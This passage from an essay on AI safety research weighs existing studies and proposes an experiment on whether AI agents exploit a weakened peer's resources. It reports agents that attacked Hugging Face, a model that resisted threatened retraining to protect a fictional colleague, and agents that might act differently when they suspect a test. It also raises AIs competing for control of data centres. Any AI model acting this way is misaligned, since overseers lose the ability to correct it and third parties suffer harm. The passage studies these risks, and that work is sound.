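None of these studies combines capable AIs, lasting goals and real stakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were capable and did real harm, but as far as anyone can tell they were mostly trying to pass a test, and their runs ended within days. In most of the shutdown experiments, the model had nothing of its own at risk. In one scenario, the experimenters told the model they would retrain or replace it if it disobeyed, but both the threat and the colleague the model protected were fictional.

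An experiment closer to the argument from exposure would give several agents computing time that they could keep and use for their own projects over many weeks. One agent would lose part of its defences, either in a fight with a human team or by accident, and the experimenters would record whether the others took its computing time. They could repeat this with copies of one model, different models from the same developer and models from competing developers, without casting any agent as an ally or enemy. The fight and the accident would have to cause equal damage, so that any difference in the others' response came from the fight with humans.

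Even this experiment would leave out the most important case, in which AIs compete for control of the world's data centres. The prize in the experiment would be much smaller, only a few weeks of computing time, and agents that suspected a test might leave a weakened neighbour alone to impress the experimenters. Raising the stakes enough to remove that doubt would mean giving possibly misaligned AIs resources that humans could not easily take back.
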